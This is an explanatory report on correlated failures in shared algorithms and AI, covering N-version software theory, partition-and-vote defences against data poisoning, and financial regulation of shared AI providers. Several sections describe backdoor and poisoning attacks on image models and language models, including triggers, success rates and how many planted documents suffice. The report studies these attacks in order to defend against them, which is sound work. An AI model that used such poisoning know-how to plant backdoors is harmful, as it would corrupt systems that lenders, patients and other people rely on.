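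Majority votes among three versions also did better on average than single versions, failing about one-seventeenth as often in the Knight–Leveson data and one-thirtieth as often in the NASA data. But *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) points out that some groups of three were considerably less reliable than some single versions. A buyer gets one particular combination, so a good average doesn't guarantee that theirs will be reliable.

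### Eckhardt and Lee's explanation

A year before the 1986 paper, NASA researchers Eckhardt and Lee explained mathematically why programs written separately would fail together. *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (1985) considers all the versions that programmers might write for a given task and defines θ(x) as the proportion of those versions that would fail on input x. θ is high for hard inputs and close to zero for easy ones.

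Suppose two teams work entirely separately. On any given input x, each team's version fails with probability θ(x), so both fail with probability θ(x)². To get the overall rate of joint failure, average this over all the inputs:

chance that both fail = mean of θ² = (mean of θ)² + variance of θ

The first term is the independence baseline. The second is zero only if every input is equally hard, and positive otherwise. Any variation in difficulty therefore raises joint failures above the baseline, as it does when language models answer a mix of easy and hard questions.

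For example, suppose 1% of inputs are hard, with a θ of 0.5, and θ is 0.001 for the rest.

| | Hard inputs (1%) | Other inputs (99%) | All inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One version fails | 50% | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| Both versions fail | 25% | 0.0001% | 0.25% |

If the versions failed independently, two would fail together on about 0.0036% of inputs, the square of the 0.6% average failure rate. The actual rate of joint failure is roughly 70 times higher, though still less than half the failure rate of one version. When one version fails, the input is probably a hard one, so the other's chance of failing rises from 0.6% to about 42%.

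The 0.25% figure assumes that one correct version is enough, for example because a person resolves every disagreement correctly. A majority vote does much worse. On the hard inputs, two or more of three versions fail half the time, so the vote fails on about 0.5% of all inputs, barely better than a single version's 0.6%, and adding more versions can't bring this below 0.5%. If 60% of possible versions failed on each hard input instead of half, a vote among enough versions would be wrong on nearly all of the hard inputs and would do worse overall than one version. Eckhardt and Lee prove that voting reduces the average failure rate if no more than half of the possible versions fail on any input. A deployer that can't be sure of this should send disagreements to a person rather than let the majority decide.

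The same reasoning applies to machinery. Littlewood (1996), in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*, gives the example of an emergency cooling system with two similar pumps. If one fails, conditions are probably harsh, so the other is more likely to fail too. A recession could affect lenders in the same way by making many borrowers harder to judge at once.

### Making the versions different on purpose

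Eckhardt and Lee's model assumes that every team draws on the same range of methods. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, considered what happens when a project deliberately gives teams different methods. Each method, A and B, then has its own difficulty function:

chance that both fail = (mean of θA) × (mean of θB) + covariance of θA and θB

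Covariance measures whether the two functions tend to be high on the same inputs. Unlike a variance, it can be negative, if inputs that are hard for one method tend to be easy for the other. The versions would then fail together less often than if their failures were statistically independent.

In the example above, suppose each method still finds 1% of inputs hard, but a different 1%. Both versions would then fail on about 0.0011% of inputs, which is a third of the independence baseline and less than a two-hundredth of the rate for two versions made the same way. If the two methods shared half of their hard inputs, the rate would be 0.13%, about half the rate for two versions made the same way, so most of the benefit depends on avoiding overlap.

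Negative covariance is possible but hard to establish in advance. According to Littlewood and colleagues, Littlewood and Miller found positive correlation in the Knight–Leveson data and negative correlation in another, rather contrived experiment.

Using different methods is still sensible for a buyer who doesn't know which is better. For any two numbers a and b, the product ab is at most the average of a² and b². One A version and one B version are therefore no more likely to fail together, on average, than two versions made by a method chosen at random. Popov and colleagues likewise conclude that requiring different methods limits the worst case when nobody knows how reliable each will be.

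This guarantee doesn't cover cases where one method is known to be much better, because two versions made with that method may beat a mixed pair. It also doesn't cover majority votes among three versions, where using different methods can make the result worse.

### Different data, features, methods or rules

Decision tools can differ in several ways, and each leaves some faults in common.

| What differs | Example for a lender | Faults the tools could still share |
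|---|---|---|
| Data | Credit-bureau records for one model, bank transactions for the other | A poor definition of a good borrower |
| Features | Past missed payments for one model, income and current debts for the other | Errors in a file that supplies both |
| Method | A statistical formula and a decision tree | Corrupted training data |
| A simple rule as a check | Review any refusal of someone with low debts and no missed payments | Wrong records about the applicant |

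In the Equifax error, a second formula that used the same Equifax attributes would have received the same wrong dates, but a model based on bank transactions would not have. Using different data also offers some protection against poisoning, provided that the attacker can't reach both sources. It is usually the most expensive option, because it requires collecting and maintaining a second set of records. Using a different method on existing data costs less, but protects mainly against coding errors and the weaknesses of one technique.

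Even very different inputs do not guarantee that programs will fail independently. Aircraft carry instruments that estimate speed or altitude using different physical principles, but Littlewood and colleagues caution that the programs processing their readings can still fail on the same occasions.

A simple rule can be worth adding even if it is much less accurate than the main model. Suppose a lender refuses 2,000 applicants, 100 of them wrongly. If a rule flags 60 of the wrong refusals and 5% of the correct ones, staff would review 155 applications and could reverse 60 mistakes. A handwritten rule has no training data to poison, and staff can see why it flagged a case. But applicants who learn the rule may be able to game it, and it misses the other 40 wrong refusals.

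### What a second version costs

A second version roughly doubles the cost of programming, and somebody has to coordinate the teams and handle disagreements. Keeping the teams apart can also do harm. Airbus used different software versions in its A320, A330 and A340 aircraft, but Boeing decided against this for the 777 because it would have restricted discussion between software and system engineers, which Boeing relied on to catch errors in the requirements.

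Those errors matter for decision tools too. A hospital may want to know which patients need treatment but ask two vendors to predict which patients will receive it. Both models may then overlook people who previously went untreated. Letting the vendors talk to doctors might prevent more mistakes than keeping the vendors apart from each other.

The money for a second version could instead be spent on improving the first. In an experiment that Littlewood and colleagues describe, a second version took over when a check rejected the first one's output, which prevented about 70% of failures. Achieving a similar improvement by testing a single version could cost more than writing a second, because the faults that cause the most failures tend to surface first and further testing brings diminishing returns. Knight and Leveson complained that hardly any of the university experiments had compared the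 two approaches.

Language models have made programs much cheaper to write. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that people have started using these models to produce many versions of a program from one specification. The versions may still share faults, since even models from competing companies make many of the same mistakes.

Recent evidence on deliberately making decision tools different is indirect. Begin and colleagues' results support mixing models from different developers, and Bommasani and colleagues' 2022 results suggest that using different training data would help. Neither team tested tools deliberately designed to differ on real decisions about loans, jobs or patients.

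A deployer that buys two different tools also needs enough cases to test them together. To be 99% confident that a pair fails together no more than once in 1,000 cases, it would need to test about 4,600 representative cases without a joint failure. For a limit of once in 10,000 cases, it would need about 46,000.

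## Splitting the training data among many models

Models trained on different data are less likely to make the same mistakes, but collecting a second set of records is expensive. A provider can instead divide the records it already has and train a separate model on each part. In one design, the models vote and every deployer receives the winning answer, which protects against data poisoning. In another, each deployer receives a different model, so a person whom one model misjudges may be judged correctly by another.

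### One record, one vote

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) introduced the voting design. A hash function turns each record's contents into a number that determines which part of the training data the record joins. The provider trains one model on each part and takes the models' most common answer. Because a record's place depends only on its own contents, inserting a new record doesn't move any others, so it affects at most one model.

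Suppose that 700 of a provider's 1,000 models vote to approve a loan and 300 vote to refuse it. In the worst case, every record that an attacker inserts turns one approval into a refusal, which narrows the gap by two votes. After 199 insertions the count would be 501 to 499, so fewer than 200 inserted records cannot change the result. The 200th could produce a tie. In general:

insertions or deletions tolerated = (winner's votes − runner-up's votes) / 2

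The provider subtracts one vote from the gap if the runner-up would win a tie, then halves the gap and rounds down. Altering an existing record counts as two changes, since the old version leaves one part of the data and the new version may join another. The 700–300 vote therefore withstands only 99 altered records.

The guarantee applies to each decision separately. It holds whatever the attacker writes in the records, and it covers backdoors. It also holds if the provider's data is already poisoned, because as long as the attacker inserted fewer than 200 of the records, training on clean data would have produced the same approval. A lender could treat a narrow vote as a warning and pass the decision to a person.

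Even a unanimous vote among k models tolerates at most k/2 changes. A provider would need about 500 models that all agreed to guarantee an answer against 250 poisoned documents, the number that backdoored language models in the 2025 experiment.

### What the guarantee costs in accuracy

Each model learns from fewer records as the number of models grows. Levine and Feizi measured the effect on three collections of images.

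| Training images | Models | Accuracy of the vote | Changes tolerated for at least half the test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60,000 handwritten digits | 1,200 | 95.9% | 448 |
| 60,000 handwritten digits | 3,000 | 93.4% | 509 |
| 50,000 small photographs in ten categories | 50 | 70.2% | 9 |
| 50,000 small photographs in ten categories | 250 | 55.7% | 5 |
| 50,000 small photographs in ten categories | 1,000 | 44.5% | None |
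| 39,209 German traffic signs | 50 | 89.2% | 20 |
| 39,209 German traffic signs | 100 | 55.9% | 4 |

The method worked best on the digits. With 3,000 models, each was trained on about 20 images and was right only half the time, yet their combined vote was right 93% of the time. On the photographs and traffic signs, adding models weakened the guarantee and lowered the accuracy, because the winning label rarely leads by many votes when the individual models are weak.

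In *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, Wang and Feizi (2023) tried a harder task, with 1.28 million images in 1,000 categories. A single model was right 52.5% of the time, three models 35.9% and 16 models 18.3%. Using 16 models therefore reduced accuracy by about two-thirds, and guaranteed protection against at most eight changes to the training data. On an easier version of the task, which counted an answer as correct if the right category was among the top 100 guesses, accuracy fell only from 97.0% to 83.2%.

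Wang and Feizi suggest a rule of thumb for how many models a provider can train, which is to divide its number of records by the number needed for one sufficiently accurate model. If a good credit model takes 20,000 borrowers' records, a bureau with 20 million could train 1,000 models and a bank with 60,000 could train three. This is an advantage for large shared providers, because a provider that splits its data can use extra records to train more models, each with a vote. Extra clean data did little to protect a single language model from a backdoor.

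Training many models doesn't have to take longer than training one. Wang and Feizi used narrower models for the smaller parts of the data, and training all 16 took 2.9 hours, compared with 5.3 hours for the single large model. Running the 16 models was slower, taking 119 seconds to process 50,000 images, compared with 15 seconds for the large model.

### Protection beyond the guarantee, and its limits

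The guarantee assumes that one bad record can flip a model's vote, which real attacks seldom achieve. Wang and Feizi planted backdoors by adding a black square to some training images and changing their labels. With a single-pixel square on 1,281 images, the attack worked 67% of the time against one model and 0.35% of the time against 16. Splitting the data leaves each model with fewer poisoned examples, often too few to learn the trigger. A large square was easier to learn, so with 384 poisoned images, splitting the data reduced the attack's success rate only from 98% to 97%.

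Attackers who know about the defence may do better. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) reports that an attack designed for an ordinary model mostly failed against a vote among 800 models, but lists attacks tailored to split-and-vote systems as an open problem. Until researchers have tried such attacks, a provider should rely on the guaranteed number rather than the better test results.

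Later versions of the method are designed to get more protection from the same data. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) uses each record in several models, in a fixed pattern that strengthens the guarantee. Wang and Feizi list other versions that hold a run-off between the leading answers or train each model on data from a different period. Training by period suits a provider that collects records continuously, because an attacker who has been active for only a month can't have tampered with the older models' data.

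Better voting methods may bring little further improvement. According to *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022), splitting the data and voting is already within a constant factor of the best possible defence if each model learns from as few examples as possible. This result depends on the unproved conjecture in the title. If the conjecture is true, most future progress will have to come from models that need less data.

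### Do false labels require so many models?

An attacker may be able to falsify only the labels, such as whether a borrower repaid, and not the rest of the record. Levine and Feizi's second method is designed for this case. All the models share features learned from the unlabelled images, and each model learns from the labels in its own part of the data. With 1,000 models on the photographs, the vote was 89.0% accurate, compared with 44.5% for the first method, and for at least half the test images it withstood 392 false labels. However, the guarantee assumes that nobody has poisoned the component that produces the shared features.

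Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, question whether so many models are necessary. They calculate how many false labels each model can withstand, instead of assuming that one is enough to flip its vote. If ten models vote 8 to 2 and an attacker needs 60 false labels to flip any one of them, forcing a tie takes 180 false labels, because three models must change their votes. The older calculation would assume that three false labels are enough.

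On the photographs, ten models withstood a median of 219 false labels by this method, compared with 173 for 1,000 models. In several tests, one model trained on all the data had a stronger guarantee than any split version. However, the main calculations cover only false labels, and they treat neural networks as infinitely wide, so they are only approximate for real ones. The results are a good reason not to split data more finely than necessary, but they don't show that a single model can withstand invented records.

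### Why language models are harder to split

Language models need this protection more than most other models because they learn from web text that almost anyone can add to, but they also need far more data. If a developer divided the 260 billion tokens behind the largest model in the 250-document experiment among 500 models, each would get 520 million tokens, enough to train a model with only about 26 million parameters instead of 13 billion.

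Splitting the training data 16 ways would leave enough text to train models of about 800 million parameters each. If each model took 250 documents to backdoor, an attacker who couldn't steer documents towards particular models would need to plant about 4,000 to backdoor them all. That figure is an extrapolation, and the split would still be guaranteed to tolerate only eight planted documents.

Voting is also awkward when the output is text. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) points out that an answer of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of about 50,000 has 50,000^100 possible forms. If every model writes a complete answer, small differences in wording split the votes. If the models vote on one token at a time, they all have to wait for each count. Changing one token also affects every later one, so a guarantee for the tenth token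 is useful only if the first nine are safe too.

Ghitu and Wicker tested token-by-token voting among 20 models trained on people's preferences between answers. With the standard method, the guarantee covered about the first six tokens of an answer against one poisoned record, but less than one token on average against nine records. They also devised a weaker guarantee that only rules out a particular harmful answer. It covered 20 to 25 tokens against one poisoned record, and eight or nine tokens against nine records.

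The researchers' largest test required a model to choose the right tool from 150. They divided 50,000 examples into 500 parts, fine-tuned a copy of the same small language model on each, and had the copies vote. The vote was correct 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model without fine-tuning, and in the median case an attacker would have needed to poison at least 249 examples to change the result. Each response took 150 seconds on one graphics processor instead of 0.3. Running all the copies at once would remove the delay but would still require enough computing power for 500 models.

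Many decision tools avoid the wording problem because they choose from a few fixed answers, such as "approve", "refuse" or "ask a person". A loan decision can also wait 150 seconds. But all 500 copies came from one pretrained model, and the guarantee covers only the fine-tuning examples, so a backdoor planted in the web text used to pretrain that model could affect every vote.

### Accurate models that rarely all fail the same person

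If the models vote, all deployers still share the majority's mistakes. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) instead considers giving each deployer a different model. The goal is to produce several models that are each accurate but rarely all misjudge the same person.

Let q be the chance that a model trained on a random sample of records misjudges a given applicant. If t models learn from independent samples of the same size, the chance that all of them misjudge the applicant is q^t. With three models and a q of 0.1, that chance is 0.001. If q is 1 because the records contain nothing that distinguishes the applicant from a bad risk, adding more models doesn't reduce the chance that they all fail.

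The formula holds for one person at a time. It would understate joint failure if applied to an average error rate, because some people are harder to judge than others, just as some inputs are harder in Eckhardt and Lee's model.

Keeping the models separate helps wrongly refused applicants more than it helps lenders. Suppose each of three independent models has a 10% chance of misjudging a creditworthy applicant.

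| | Chance that a given lender is wrong | Chance that all three lenders are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The models vote and all lenders use the result | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| Each lender uses a different model | 10% | 0.1% |

Each lender would prefer that the models vote, because voting makes fewer mistakes, while an applicant would rather have three chances of approval. Using separate models also removes the protection that voting gives against poisoning. A poisoned record can reach only one lender's model, but the other models can't outvote that one.

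Each of the three models in the table has its own full sample. If a fixed number of records is split among the models instead, each gets fewer, so q rises. Cohen and colleagues use an earlier theorem to show that splitting can still help. For a class of rules with complexity d, the joint error of two models trained on separate samples of n records is at most of order d/n. A single model's error can be of order (d/n) × log(n/d), which is larger when there are many records. This compares worst cases and assumes that some rule in the class is always right.

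### When retraining on the same data helps

Most training methods involve random choices, such as the initial values of the parameters and the order of the records. A provider could therefore produce several different models by retraining on the same data. Whether this makes the models less likely to fail together depends on why they fail. The table shows two extreme cases, in both of which any single model has a 10% chance of failing.

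| Cause of the mistake | Three models, separate samples | Three models, same sample |
|---|---|---|
| Unlucky random choices in training | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| An unrepresentative sample | 0.1% | 10% |

Cohen and colleagues identify a property that puts an algorithm close to the first case. An algorithm is replicable if, with its random choices held fixed, it nearly always produces the same model from different samples. For their result it is enough that the prediction about each person nearly always stays the same. Let ρ be the largest allowed chance that it changes. If q is below one half, then for at least a share 1 − √ρ of samples:

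chance that all k models fail ≤ (2q + √ρ)^k

For most samples, replicability limits the chance that models trained with independent random choices all misjudge the same person. The proof uses a grid with a row for each set of random choices and a column for each sample, where each entry records whether the resulting model judges the person correctly. Replicability means that most rows have nearly the same result all the way across. If the average error is q, at most a share 2q of the rows can be wrong more than half the time. In all but a share √ρ of the columns, at most a share √ρ of the entries differ from their row's usual result. For a sample in one of these columns, a fresh set of random choices therefore fails with probability at most 2q + √ρ, and k independent sets all fail with probability at most (2q + √ρ)^k.

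For example, if q is 0.05 and ρ is 0.0001, the probability that three models all fail is at most 0.13% for at least 99% of samples. This limit does not apply to the other 1% of samples, so the overall bound is about 1.1%, and training more models could not bring it below 1%. Using three separate samples would give a bound of 0.0125%.

Replicability also requires a lot of data, because the number of records needed grows at least roughly as 1/ρ². Cohen and colleagues therefore recommend separate samples unless the provider needs replicability for another reason.

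### A group missing from the data

Cohen and colleagues prove that for some problems, reducing the chance of joint failure to γ takes at least c·log(1/γ) times as many records as training one accurate model, where c is a constant. Training more models on the same records doesn't remove this requirement, because retraining can't add information that the records lack.

For example, a rare group of creditworthy people, say one borrower in 1,000, may have records that look unlike everyone else's. A random sample of 1,000 borrowers has a 37% chance of containing none of them, and every model trained on that sample may then refuse the whole group. With 7,000 borrowers, the chance falls to about 0.09%. Each further 2,300 records reduce it tenfold, so the number of records needed grows slowly as the acceptable chance shrinks.

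This calculation depends on the assumption of random sampling. If a lender has always refused a certain group, collecting more of its records won't add any repayments from that group. A second lender's records might help, and so might approving a random sample of low-scoring applicants, as Bana recommends for hiring.

Training on separate samples helps less when lenders build on the same pretrained model. Suppose one in ten pretrained models has a weakness that gives a 70% chance of misjudging a certain applicant, and the others give a chance of about 3.3%. The average is still 10%. If three lenders build on separately trained models, all three misjudge the applicant 0.1% of the time, as before. If they build on the same model, all three misjudge the applicant 3.4% of the time, almost always because that model has the weakness.

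The theory covers only yes-or-no judgements with a fixed right answer, but whether someone repays a loan depends partly on later events, such as losing a job, which can make every model wrong together. Cohen and colleagues leave rankings and numerical scores to future work, although most shared algorithms in hiring and lending produce one or the other. They also did not test the idea on real decisions, so the theory is better evidence about what kind of data to collect than about how much a bank would gain.

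### Combining algorithms inside one provider

Hedden and Raghavan accept that several different hiring algorithms have an advantage over a single one of similar quality, because their combined judgements contain more information. Different algorithms are also more likely to give unfamiliar kinds of candidates a chance, and employers can learn from the results.

But one provider could combine all those algorithms into an ensemble, a single system that merges their results. Hedden and Raghavan argue that this can do at least as well as the separate algorithms, and often better. The ensemble can use all of the rankings, while an employer with one algorithm has only that algorithm's ranking.

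They doubt that this is practical, with good reason. Competing vendors have little incentive to hand over their best products, and the algorithms may require different records about each person. A provider could build all the models itself, but they would probably resemble one another more than rivals' products do. It would also have to pay to maintain differences that its customers can't see, and might be tempted to drop the less accurate models.

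An ensemble also leaves a single point of attack. An intruder who controls the provider's release system can replace the code that counts the votes without poisoning any training record, and one outage can stop every model. An error in the inputs, like Equifax's frozen date, would reach all the models at once.

The provider could reduce this risk by having separate companies run the models and letting each deployer count the votes, which takes very little computing. If five companies each had an independent 10% chance of a breach in a year, an intruder would have a 0.9% chance of controlling at least three of them, enough to overturn a unanimous vote. But theft would become easier because every company would need the applicants' records. The chance that at least one of the five was breached would be 41%, compared with 10% for a single provider.

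## Financial supervision of shared AI and cloud providers

A single customer can seldom check whether a provider keeps a promise to split its training data or test its updates. EU and UK financial regulators can now inspect some of the technology companies that banks and insurers share. They have started with cloud companies, which rent out computing over the internet, and other large technology suppliers, but have not yet included a specialist AI developer.

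### How many firms share a supplier

*Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (Bank of England, 2024) reports the results of a 2024 survey by the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how UK financial firms behave. Of the 118 firms that replied, 75% used AI. Outside suppliers had done most of the work on a third of the firms' uses of AI, up from 17% in the 2022 survey.

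The survey asked each firm to list its top three suppliers of cloud computing, of models and of data. In each category, the three most frequently named suppliers accounted for 73% of cloud mentions, 44% of model mentions and 33% of data mentions. Since 2022, the model share had risen from 18% and the data share from 25%, while the cloud share had fallen somewhat.

The survey's percentages are shares of the supplier names that firms listed, not of spending or use. The top three model suppliers made up 44% of the model supplier names. Each of the three would have appeared on 44% of firms' lists on average if every firm listed three model suppliers, but on only about 15% if every firm listed one. The survey therefore shows that model supply was becoming more concentrated, but not how many firms a fault at one supplier would have affected.

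Most of the decisions still involved people. Firms reported some automated decision-making in 55% of uses and full autonomy in 2%. They rated only 16% of uses as highly important to the business. Gradient boosting was the most common type of model, at 32% of uses. It combines many small decision trees, and a bank can train it on its own records. Foundation models accounted for 17% of uses.

The figures are also getting old. Eurofi's *Scaling AI in the EU financial sector* (2026) reports a regulator's view that the use of AI has changed significantly since November 2024. Cambridge Network's *Cambridge report finds AI integration gap and risks in financial services* describes a newer survey of 628 organisations, in which 76% of industry respondents and 48% of regulators used OpenAI's models. These percentages aren't market shares, because an organisation can use several developers' models,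 and the industry group included 146 AI vendors and only 149 established financial institutions. They do suggest that a fault in one developer's models could affect many banks and their supervisors at once.

In November 2026, the European Central Bank (ECB) published its own assessment, *Financial stability implications of AI adoption in the financial industry* (Weistroffer, 2026). It drew on surveys, evidence from banks and investment funds, and emerging research. According to EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026), the assessment found that institutions using the same technology could face shared risks even if they used it for different tasks.

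The findings EconoTimes reports concern exposure rather than losses. The surveys used different definitions, populations and questions, so their results can't be combined to show a trend. One statistic, a rise in automated tasks on Claude.ai from 27% to 39% during 2025, describes users of a general chatbot rather than banks. The paper called for better data on how firms use AI and stronger oversight of critical providers.

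### When a shared supplier stops working

In October 2026 a Google Cloud outage affected several European financial firms for hours, and in November a Microsoft outage lasted 24 hours, according to CNA's *AI companies will likely come under EU financial supervision, regulators say*.

EU financial firms reported 3,383 major technology incidents in 2025, or about 0.18 per firm. National Law Review's *ESAs Publish First Report on Major ICT-Related Incidents Under DORA* adds that only 10% related to cybersecurity and that the direct effect on clients was often limited. Nearly a third began with a third party, according to Solutions Magazine's *Of the 3,383 incidents recorded in 2025, cybersecurity accounted for only 10%*. That is about 1,100 incidents, but the total doesn't show whether they were separate faults or a few outages that hundreds of firms each reported, which would be common-mode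 failures.

About a fifth of cyber incidents at euro zone banks between January 2025 and September 2026 came from third-party providers, according to ECB figures reported in CNA's *Outsourcing is a bigger risk than scams for euro zone banks* (2026). Malicious actions made up a relatively small share of the major incidents. These figures don't show that banks should run everything themselves, because nobody knows how often in-house replacements would have failed. The ECB also said that large providers could make banks more resilient, since these providers often have privileged access to the AI models best at cyber defence and know how to use them.

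Banks can also lose access to a supplier for legal reasons. In June 2026 a US export-control order covering two advanced AI models led their provider to suspend access, suddenly cutting off European users. Christine Lagarde, the ECB's president, described the episode in a speech reported in The Brussels Times' *Europe's banks bet on AI, but regulators warn of mounting risks*. Access to one model returned weeks later, but the other remained limited to organisations that the US administration had vetted. A European bank that relied on another American developer as its backup could lose both suppliers under a broader order.

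### When similar models react alike

Shared technology can do harm even when every supplier is working normally. If many fund managers' models respond to the same news in the same way, the managers may all sell at once, which economists call herding, and push prices down further than the news justified.

Lenders can also herd. Suppose ten lenders each make a tenth of all loans. If an error in one lender's model leads it to cut lending by 20%, total lending falls by at most 2%, but if all ten models make the same error, total lending falls by 20%. Some borrowers may then default because they can't refinance, which would make the models' pessimistic predictions look correct.

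Meng and Chen (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk*, built a model of herding in financial markets. Each AI-driven trader in it estimates an asset's value with some error, and part of the error is common to all of them. Their trades move prices, and the prices feed back into the values that the AI systems are trying to predict. The strength of this loop is:

r = φρβ / λ′

Here φ is the share of investors using AI, ρ is how similar their signals are, β is the strength of the feedback and λ′ is how far trading moves the price. A shock of size 1 causes a second round of size r, a third of size r² and so on, for a total of 1/(1 − r).

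Meng and Chen estimate φ at about 0.70, ρ at about 0.60 and β at about 0.28, and put r between 0.15 and 0.35. The total is then between 1.18 and 1.54, so losses in rare, severe episodes would be 18–54% larger than without the loop.

That range comes from the model, not from measurements of any crash. Meng and Chen inferred how many investors use AI from how similar US investment managers' holdings became between 2013 and 2024, but holdings can converge for other reasons, such as following the same index. They acknowledge that their estimate of β isn't direct causal evidence. The holdings data are also quarterly and cover few crises.

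One of the model's predictions was tested. If AI users share errors all the time, the spread of their returns should be about as wide in a crisis as in calm periods. The spread in crises was 1.08 times as wide as in calm periods for AI users, and 1.41 times as wide for investors relying on human judgement. This fits the model, but there were so few crises that the test could easily have missed a real difference.

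A more basic problem is that the paper describes markets as growing thinner as AI spreads, but in its equations each trade then moves the price less, which is normally a sign of a deeper market. The paper also misleadingly calls its 18–54% increase in losses significant next to the 0–2.5% of extra capital that regulators can require before a downturn, which is a percentage of a bank's risk-weighted assets. A loss equal to 2% of those assets would grow to about 3.1% at the top of the paper's range, an increase of 1.1 percentage points.

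Whether AI investors herd may depend on the kind of AI. *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence* (Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026) compared two kinds in a simulation where AI agents chose whether to withdraw money from a mutual fund. Agents using Q-learning, a method of learning by trial and error, all withdrew even when the fund's investments were sound. Language models never did so in that case, but their choices were hard to predict when the investments were middling.

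Anand and colleagues attribute the runs to the "hot stove effect". A learner that once lost money by staying in the fund avoids staying again, so it never learns that staying is usually profitable. Replacing these learners with language models might therefore prevent some runs but make the market harder for supervisors to predict.

Neither study tested lending. Both harms are probably limited for now because AI has little authority to act on its own. Lagarde cited a 2026 survey in which 5% of asset managers let AI make trades or investment recommendations with full or partial autonomy. But people can also herd if they all follow the same software's advice.

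### Why insurers fear linked claims

An insurer that covers many companies may have to pay when their AI systems fail. In November 2026 the University of St. Gallen published a study of this risk, commissioned by the insurer Zurich. Moneycab's *Versicherer Zurich warnt in Studie vor KI-Risiken* reports the study's main finding, that different AI systems can have surprisingly similar weaknesses.

Correlated claims are a danger for insurers. An insurer that sells 1,000 policies, each with a 1% chance of a $1 million claim in a year, expects to pay $10 million. The total typically differs from that by about $3 million if the claims are independent, but by about $22 million if every pair of claims has a correlation of just 0.05.

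The insurer would need far more capital to survive a bad year, although its average payout hasn't changed. The 1,000 policies spread the risk only as well as 20 independent ones, by the formula for the effective number of independent models, and selling another 1,000 would hardly help.

An outage at a shared supplier has an obvious cause, but when separate systems make similar mistakes, there may be no single failure that reveals the connection. According to Teleborsa's *Sistemi di AI diversi, vulnerabilità comuni*, the pattern may emerge only through claims, complaints, regulators' interventions and lawsuits involving otherwise unconnected organisations. By then, an insurer may have sold thousands of policies at too low a price.

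The study is based on 50 interviews, 36 of them with Zurich's own managers, so it is evidence of what experts fear but can't show how strongly claims are correlated. Its warning that using several AI suppliers gives companies a false sense of security is slightly overstated, because mixing models from different developers removed some of their shared errors in tests, though not all.

### The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act

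The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, places most of its duties on financial firms. They must keep registers of their technology contracts, report major incidents to the authorities, test their systems, and plan how they would leave a supplier of an important service.

The firms pass some of these duties on to their suppliers by contract. Mondaq's *Frontier AI And DORA* lists the required terms, including incident notices, disaster recovery, audits, the return of data and the right to terminate. A supplier of a critical or important service may also have to take part in threat-led penetration testing, in which specialists imitate real attackers.

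An AI developer's contracts with financial firms can require it to accept audits even if financial supervisors don't oversee it directly. In July 2026, EU supervisors issued a statement on how financial firms should manage the risks of the most advanced AI models. The statement is likely to make those contracts more demanding, but it placed no new legal duties on the developers.

Direct supervision begins when the three European Supervisory Authorities, which cover banking, insurance and securities markets, designate a supplier as critical. They start with the firms' registers, as ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025) explains. They then consider how much of the financial system relies on the supplier, how easily its customers could replace it, and what a disruption would do. The supplier has six weeks to object, according to RegTech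 Analyst's *Who are critical ICT third-party providers under DORA?*

The authorities can inspect a designated supplier, recommend changes and require a plan for making them. If the supplier withholds information or obstructs an inspection, Article 35 of the act allows a daily penalty of up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover, for up to six months. For a company with €100 billion in annual sales, the maximum is about €2.7 million a day, or about €500 million over six months.

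This penalty does not apply to a supplier that cooperates but declines to follow a recommendation. The authorities must instead put pressure on its customers. PwC Legal's *ESAs Publish First List Of Critical ICT Third-party Providers Under DORA* notes that national authorities can ultimately require financial firms to suspend, phase out or end their use of the supplier's services.

### The UK's critical third parties regime

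In the UK, HM Treasury (the finance ministry) decides which suppliers are "critical third parties". It may designate a supplier only if a failure or disruption of the supplier's services could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it, as Compare the Cloud's *The Bank of England Now Oversees Your Cloud Provider* explains. The Bank of England, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) then oversee the supplier together. The PRA is the part of the Bank that supervises banks and insurers.

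A designated supplier must follow six fundamental rules, similar to the general principles for financial firms, according to Pinsent Masons' *Cloud provider designations ‘bring UK critical third parties regime to life’*. The detailed duties, which the PRA and FCA set out in policy statements in 2024, include testing whether the supplier could keep working through a severe but plausible disruption, telling the regulators and affected customers about serious incidents, and planning for the end of a service.

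| | EU | UK |
|---|---|---|
| Who designates suppliers | Three European Supervisory Authorities | HM Treasury, after consulting the regulators |
| Main test | Reliance, ease of replacement and effect of a disruption | Threat to financial stability or confidence |
| Who reports incidents | Financial firms | Designated suppliers as well as financial firms |
| Exit planning | Financial firms plan how to leave a supplier | Designated suppliers also plan for the end of a service |
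| Sanctions on suppliers | Daily penalties; orders to customers to stop using a service | Public censure; limits or bans on serving financial firms |
| Suppliers designated | 19 | 4 |

The UK's incident rule has an advantage during an outage because the supplier can tell the regulators what went wrong and how many other firms it affects, while a bank usually knows only that a service has stopped.

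### Who is under supervision now

The EU authorities published their list in November 2025. It includes four cloud providers (Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle), two data-centre companies, three telecoms companies, and the financial data suppliers Bloomberg and LSEG. The other eight, including IBM, SAP and Accenture, mostly sell software and IT services.

The UK designated subsidiaries of the same four cloud providers from 13 July 2026. The UK government's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers* adds that oversight covers only their services to the financial sector and that more designations may follow.

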